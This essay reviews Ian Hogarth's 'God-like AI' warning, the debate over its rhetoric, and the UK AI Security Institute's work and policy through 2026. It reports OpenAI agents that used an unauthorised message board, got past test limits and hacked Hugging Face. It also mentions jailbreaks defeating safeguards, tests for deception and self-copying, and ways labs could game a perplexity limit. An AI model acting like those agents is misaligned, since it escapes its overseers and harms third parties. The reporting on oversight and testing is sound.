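O'Sullivan also argued that warnings of disaster serve the companies. If their products might end the world, the people building them appear to be its reluctant guardians, who need enormous investment and should not have to answer to an ignorant public. In Novara Media's *Cory Doctorow on the Big AI Lie*, Doctorow argued more simply that exaggerating what AI can do helps chief executives sell overpriced shares. The AI Now Institute pointed to a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits.

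Hogarth wanted the AI companies' leaders questioned under oath and their companies turned into a public body with no shareholders. But readers could forget these proposals and remember the phrase "God-like AI". An investor could then conclude that a company close to building a god must be worth a great deal. Hogarth himself held shares in such companies.

Hogarth and O'Sullivan agree on more than their language suggests. O'Sullivan dismissed Anthropic's emphasis on safety as theatre, while Hogarth thought the company was sincere but judged that competition would push it forward anyway. But both objected to a small group of technologists deciding the future without democratic control. O'Sullivan suggested that developers might have to show that a system is safe before releasing it, and that treaties might limit the most dangerous research, which is close to what Hogarth wanted.

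### Present harms

The most practical objection to "God-like" is the concern that AGI draws attention away from harm that AI already does. O'Sullivan's examples include warehouse workers whose movements software directs and monitors, and content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who suffer psychological trauma from the material they view. O'Shaughnessy accepted that governments could in theory deal with both kinds of risk, but pointed out that their time, money and political capital are limited.

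O'Shaughnessy had evidence for this. In 2023, the White House negotiated voluntary safety commitments with AI companies, but these covered only future models more powerful than any then available and largely left out the products companies were already selling. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to Congress, he proposed licences for powerful future systems and dismissed questions about privacy and copyright.

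Müller and Spielkamp objected to the arithmetic often used to justify such priorities. Multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live produces an expected loss that outweighs any present injustice. The 1% is only an opinion, since nobody can observe repeated extinctions and count them. They also suggested that human rights abuses could leave democracies too weak to cooperate against an existential threat, so neglecting present harms might make extinction more likely.

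Hogarth's case does not depend on counting future generations. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. That figure is open to the same doubt about where the 1% comes from, but assuming the risk is zero is also a guess.

Hogarth had anticipated the charge of distraction. He described two paths to disaster, one of which "harms specific groups of people and is already doing so". According to the blogger, he also cited Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of AI hype, who wanted governments to directly regulate exploitative labour practices and the lack of transparency. In May 2023, Hogarth gave an interview to Novara Media, a left-wing British outlet. The summary of *God-Like AI Is Closer Than You Think. Aaron Meets Ian Hogarth* lists among his worries the automation of potentially millions of jobs and a machine that could augment its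 own intelligence.

Other writers rejected the choice between present harms and extinction risk. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that people who fear extinction should talk about present harms too, and Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, wanted regulators to address both. Some measures would do so, such as the record of security problems that Hogarth wanted from the labs, which would help today's users as well as people worried about future systems. But mentioning present harms does not ensure that governments spend time on them. Most of Hogarth's demands concerned God-like AI, and he proposed nothing comparable for the warehouse worker.

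### "Race"

The objection to the word "race" is that using it may help to create one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised this problem in a 2018 conference paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage: Rhetoric and Risks*.

Grace's game shows how the word could have this effect. With a 50% chance of destruction, each side does best to copy the other, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose a side thinks its rival will build with probability p. Its expected payoff is −10p if it holds back and −1 − 5p if it builds, so building is better when p is above 20%. If talk of a race raises each side's estimate from 10% to 30% and changes nothing else, both build, and each gets −6 when it could have had 0.

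*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar point about states. Racing may be justified if a rival is certain to race, but the paper calls such certainty implausible and argues that a state can influence its rival's choice through deterrence and cooperation. O'Sullivan described how the belief that rivals will race regardless spreads among companies, each of which cites a less careful competitor as its reason to hurry.

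People who fear AI have also started some of the competition. Mowshowitz recalled that Elon Musk helped found OpenAI because he was unhappy with DeepMind, and that people unhappy with OpenAI then founded Anthropic. In April 2023, a few weeks after calling for a pause, Musk announced another AI company. The AI Now Institute argued that warnings of extinction had also encouraged the United States to treat AI as an arms race with China and to tighten export controls.

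This criticism applies only partly to a call to slow down. Hogarth did not urge any side to win, and the race he described was mainly between companies. By the blogger's account, he thought the Chinese Communist Party unlikely to allow an AGI that could become more powerful than Xi Jinping, so he was not using China as a reason to hurry. He also tried to raise his readers' estimate of the danger. In Grace's game, if the chance of destruction rises from 50% to 60%, building is the better choice only when p is above 50%. Two sides that put p at 30% would then hold back.

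The warning backfires with readers who believe in the race but not in the danger. A politician who accepts that rivals are close to a decisive technology, but dismisses the danger as science fiction, has a reason to speed up. Hogarth could have reduced this risk by writing more about cases of restraint. In the week that Mowshowitz discussed the essay, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, and China published draft rules that looked likely to hold back its own developers. People had been insisting for weeks that neither OpenAI nor China would ever slow down. Neither acted out of fear of extinction, however, and Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's delay would make no difference in the long run.

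## Hogarth in government, and what became of his demands

In April 2023, the month Hogarth's essay appeared, the British government committed £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. On 18 June the government announced that Hogarth would chair the taskforce, a role he did without pay. The announcement praised his start-ups and the State of AI Report but did not mention the essay, so it is unclear how much the essay had to do with his appointment.

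The government modelled Hogarth's team on its Vaccine Taskforce, a small group that had secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines and had unusual freedom to make decisions. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. His team had to research AI safety ahead of the first global summit on the subject, at Bletchley Park that November, and help develop shared international standards. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised the team early or priority access to their models. When Time interviewed Hogarth two months later, he would not say what access the government had obtained.

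### From one researcher to an institute

When Hogarth arrived, the science department employed one specialist in frontier AI, who had three years' experience. By September 2023, when the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report, its team had more than 50 years' combined experience. Headcounts are a better measure of its growth than combined experience. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) reported 23 technical researchers, and by mid-2026 the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

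The Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023, the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

Hogarth told Time that the taskforce would put near-term risks first, although his essay had focused on superintelligence. Companies were investing heavily in coding tools, which would also help people develop cyberattacks, and AI might make it easier to design and produce dangerous pathogens. He thought £100 million could make a difference, even though companies were spending that much on a single training run, because safety research costs much less.

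His choice of cyberattacks now looks shrewd. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, told a committee of MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Byrne (2026), the MP who had asked about the subject, published the exchange the same day in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

The change from "safety" to "security" in 2025 narrowed the institute's work. It would study weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would no longer cover bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's "focus from the start has been on security". That fits what he told Time but not the institute's founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's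 *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which listed bias and discrimination among the subjects of the institute's first tests.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) described the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory as a turn towards defence. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services. The agreement gives the government some reason to hope that its own testers find little wrong with Anthropic's products.

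### Whether testing is a step towards the island

The institute tests leading models before companies release them. This resembles one part of Hogarth's island proposal, in which a system would have to pass an inspection before leaving the island. According to the institute's founding document, its tests would look for signs that a system could deceive its operators, copy itself or help to create more powerful systems. Its staff also published Inspect, free software for running such tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, counted similar bodies in ten other countries. An international island would need these people and tools, which would take time to assemble.

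But the AI Security Institute can only report what it finds. It cannot block the release of a model the way a drug regulator can keep a medicine off the market. Its founding document stated that it was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. In April 2024 its researchers tested publicly available models and found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, could defeat their safeguards. The institute announced the finding in its *Fourth progress report* (2024) but could not order the companies to fix the models.

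Tests before release also come late for the danger that worried Hogarth most, because a system could escape control during development. Something like this happened on a small scale in July 2026, when several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) communicated through an unauthorised message board, got past the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Hogarth's proposed island would put the laboratory itself under supervision.

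The institute has no legal power to compel companies to share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri explained. In September 2026 the White House asked the labs to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Britain got its access back after 17 days, but the episode showed that a foreign government could interrupt the institute's main work with a request.

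Hogarth's public position on regulation had softened by then. A year after calling for significant regulation, he listed the main beliefs behind the government's AI strategy in the 2024 progress report, including that premature or overly broad regulation can damage innovation. As chair of a government body, he could hardly attack government policy, and "premature" leaves room for rules later. Britain had a respected testing body but no law giving that body power over the labs. The institute has built some of what an island would need, but up to the end of 2026 Britain used it as a substitute for regulating the labs.

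### What Hogarth sold and what he kept

Hogarth owned shares in companies whose work his staff would examine. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a public register from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists four holdings directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, as well as his stake in Faculty, an AI company outside that scope. He kept his shares in Stability AI, which makes image generators, but arranged not to profit from them personally.

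He sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, regardless of what they were worth on the day of the sale, so he had nothing to gain from a decision that raised a company's value, such as a favourable test result. The rule may have cost him a lot of money, since Anthropic's value rose many times over in the following years.

Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural, his venture capital firm. He agreed to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. He also gave up any direct economic interest in those companies, except as a passive minority investor in a shared fund. He took no part in government purchases from companies he had a financial interest in, and he promised not to pass on confidential information.

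That promise is the weakest of the safeguards. A chair who learns what unreleased models can do also learns which start-ups they might make obsolete, and can act on this without telling anyone. There is no evidence that Hogarth did so, but even if he recuses himself from one set of investments, he still has that knowledge when he considers the next.

MPs raised a similar problem in 2026 about Matt Clifford, former vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board. Clifford took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, the government's research funding agency. In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest. She asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage through recusal. Hogarth's arrangement was stricter about ownership, since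 he had to give up his stake in Anthropic, but it relied on recusal for his continuing work as an investor.

### Who chairs the institute now

The register lists 9 December 2025 as the end of Hogarth's last term, but officials last updated it in February 2025, so the date does not show that he left. The AI Security Institute's website still listed him as chair in June 2026. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced a new vice-chair without naming the chair. No successor to Hogarth is known. He probably stayed beyond his listed term, but it is not certain that he still held the post in December 2026.

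Other people run the institute from day to day. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up the institute, had become its director.

### Questions under oath

Hogarth's demand for sworn hearings came closest to being met within weeks, when Sam Altman testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, testified beside him as an independent expert. When a question about his worst fear came up, Altman talked about jobs. Marcus told the senators that Altman had not really answered the question, and Altman then said that the industry could do significant harm to the world.

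Besides testimony, Hogarth had asked for the labs' records of security problems and evidence that the labs understood their own systems, but the senators obtained neither. Later that year the Senate held a series of AI forums, mostly in private and without sworn testimony.

In Britain, MPs questioned the prime minister about the labs. Burnham had asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their research and how worried they were about the pace of progress. Hogarth had wanted the labs' leaders to answer much the same questions, but in public and under oath.

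Hogarth's suggestion that lab staff should press their own leaders has had a mixed result. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. A resignation attracts attention, but it also removes from the lab one of the people best placed to question its leaders.

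### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside scrutiny has made more progress than any of his other demands. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

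Someone inside a company can see problems that never reach a public report, and can study a system months before release. Such access comes much closer to the record Hogarth wanted than a test of a finished model does. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is generous, because the METR staff are there by Anthropic's agreement, while bank examiners act for a regulator with legal powers and a bank cannot ask them to leave.

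The redactions have already caused a dispute. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of a lab's defences would help people get past them. But readers cannot judge whether a redaction is narrow without seeing what it removed. One remedy would be to let a public body read the complete version, and the institute already has staff who could understand it.

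### Merger

OpenAI made its "merge and assist" pledge in 2018. Under its charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that a rival project would succeed within two years. There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever acted on the pledge. It is unclear how much the pledge still constrains the company, because OpenAI restructured in 2025 and now has ordinary shareholders as well as the foundation that controls it.

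OpenAI can keep the pledge indefinitely without doing anything, because it decides for itself whether a rival is close enough to AGI and careful enough to deserve help. OpenAI came closest to a merger in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman for a few days and reportedly asked Anthropic about combining the companies. Anthropic declined. The board was trying to get through a crisis and did not invoke the pledge.

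### Lab leaders who ask for limits

Hogarth had hoped that a lab leader would guide the others to a safer path, and by late 2026 several had begun to try. Amodei called on governments in September to "pace the frontier". On 30 November OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

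Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing an agreed limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. A lower figure means better prediction, and a model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1. Perplexity takes little computation and gives a single number, which makes it attractive for an agreement between rivals.

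Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

These are serious faults in a limit. A lab could blur a model's predictions slightly before the measurement, which would worsen its score without removing anything it had learned. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at long tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A lab that kept honestly to the limit might then fall behind one that evaded it, which would recreate the pressure the agreement was meant to relieve.

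The exchange is still the clearest sign of the statesmanship Hogarth hoped for, because two leading rivals publicly discussed how to slow each other down. By early December they had made offers but reached no agreement.

### Whether the race went on

Hogarth expected the race to continue, and it did. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a length as within reach if a model succeeds half the time. AI could complete tasks of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

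METR's result shows fast progress, though a company without rivals might also progress quickly. Fundraising is better evidence of competition. Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public, which is close to the opposite of becoming a public research body like CERN. The filing also shows an attempt to limit investors' influence. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026), a trust whose members may not directly hold company stock elects most of the board, and the founders control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Shareholders therefore could not force Anthropic to hurry. But Hogarth's worry about Anthropic concerned its rivals, which this structure does not slow down.

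The labs' own leaders supplied the most direct evidence. Burnham told MPs that even people at the labs were becoming worried that development was accelerating without guardrails. They were in the same position as the researcher in Hogarth's essay, who feared what was coming but kept working.

### Whether governments waited for a catastrophe

His other forecast, that it would probably take a catastrophe to wake the public and governments, has been less accurate. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In 2024, the European Union passed its AI Act, which places legal duties on companies that develop the most capable models. Neither step followed an AI catastrophe.

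Britain in autumn 2026 is a harder test, because politicians there were asking whether to bind the labs by law. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised to do so. After the Hugging Face incident, Onwurah asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, Stan (2026) reported that Narayan thought the risks had grown and that testing alone was not enough. By October, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described louder calls for regulation and asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose.

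In late November a cyberattack forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. Days later the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned him in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they called this highly uncertain. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

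Burnham responded the next day. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. Burnham created a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair himself, and pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences. He took these steps without a catastrophe to prompt them, though one ministry had been disrupted for a few days.

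His measures would put new legal duties on organisations that might be attacked with AI, but not on the labs that build it. He only asked AI companies to be transparent, and offered them the institute's help. The bill he promised to pass would require providers of essential services, such as health, energy and water, to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that cut corners. Hogarth's forecast was wrong about attention and spending, but it has not yet been proved wrong about binding rules for the labs in Britain.

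Burnham put his hopes for stronger action in a "Manchester Compact" among the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argued that Britain could lead on such guardrails but needed the support of the United States and China. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before Britain takes over the presidency at a G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham hopes to agree the compact at the summit Britain will host in November 2027, but he admitted that the world could not wait that long. If METR's rate holds, AI will by then be able to complete tasks about ten times as long as it could when he spoke.
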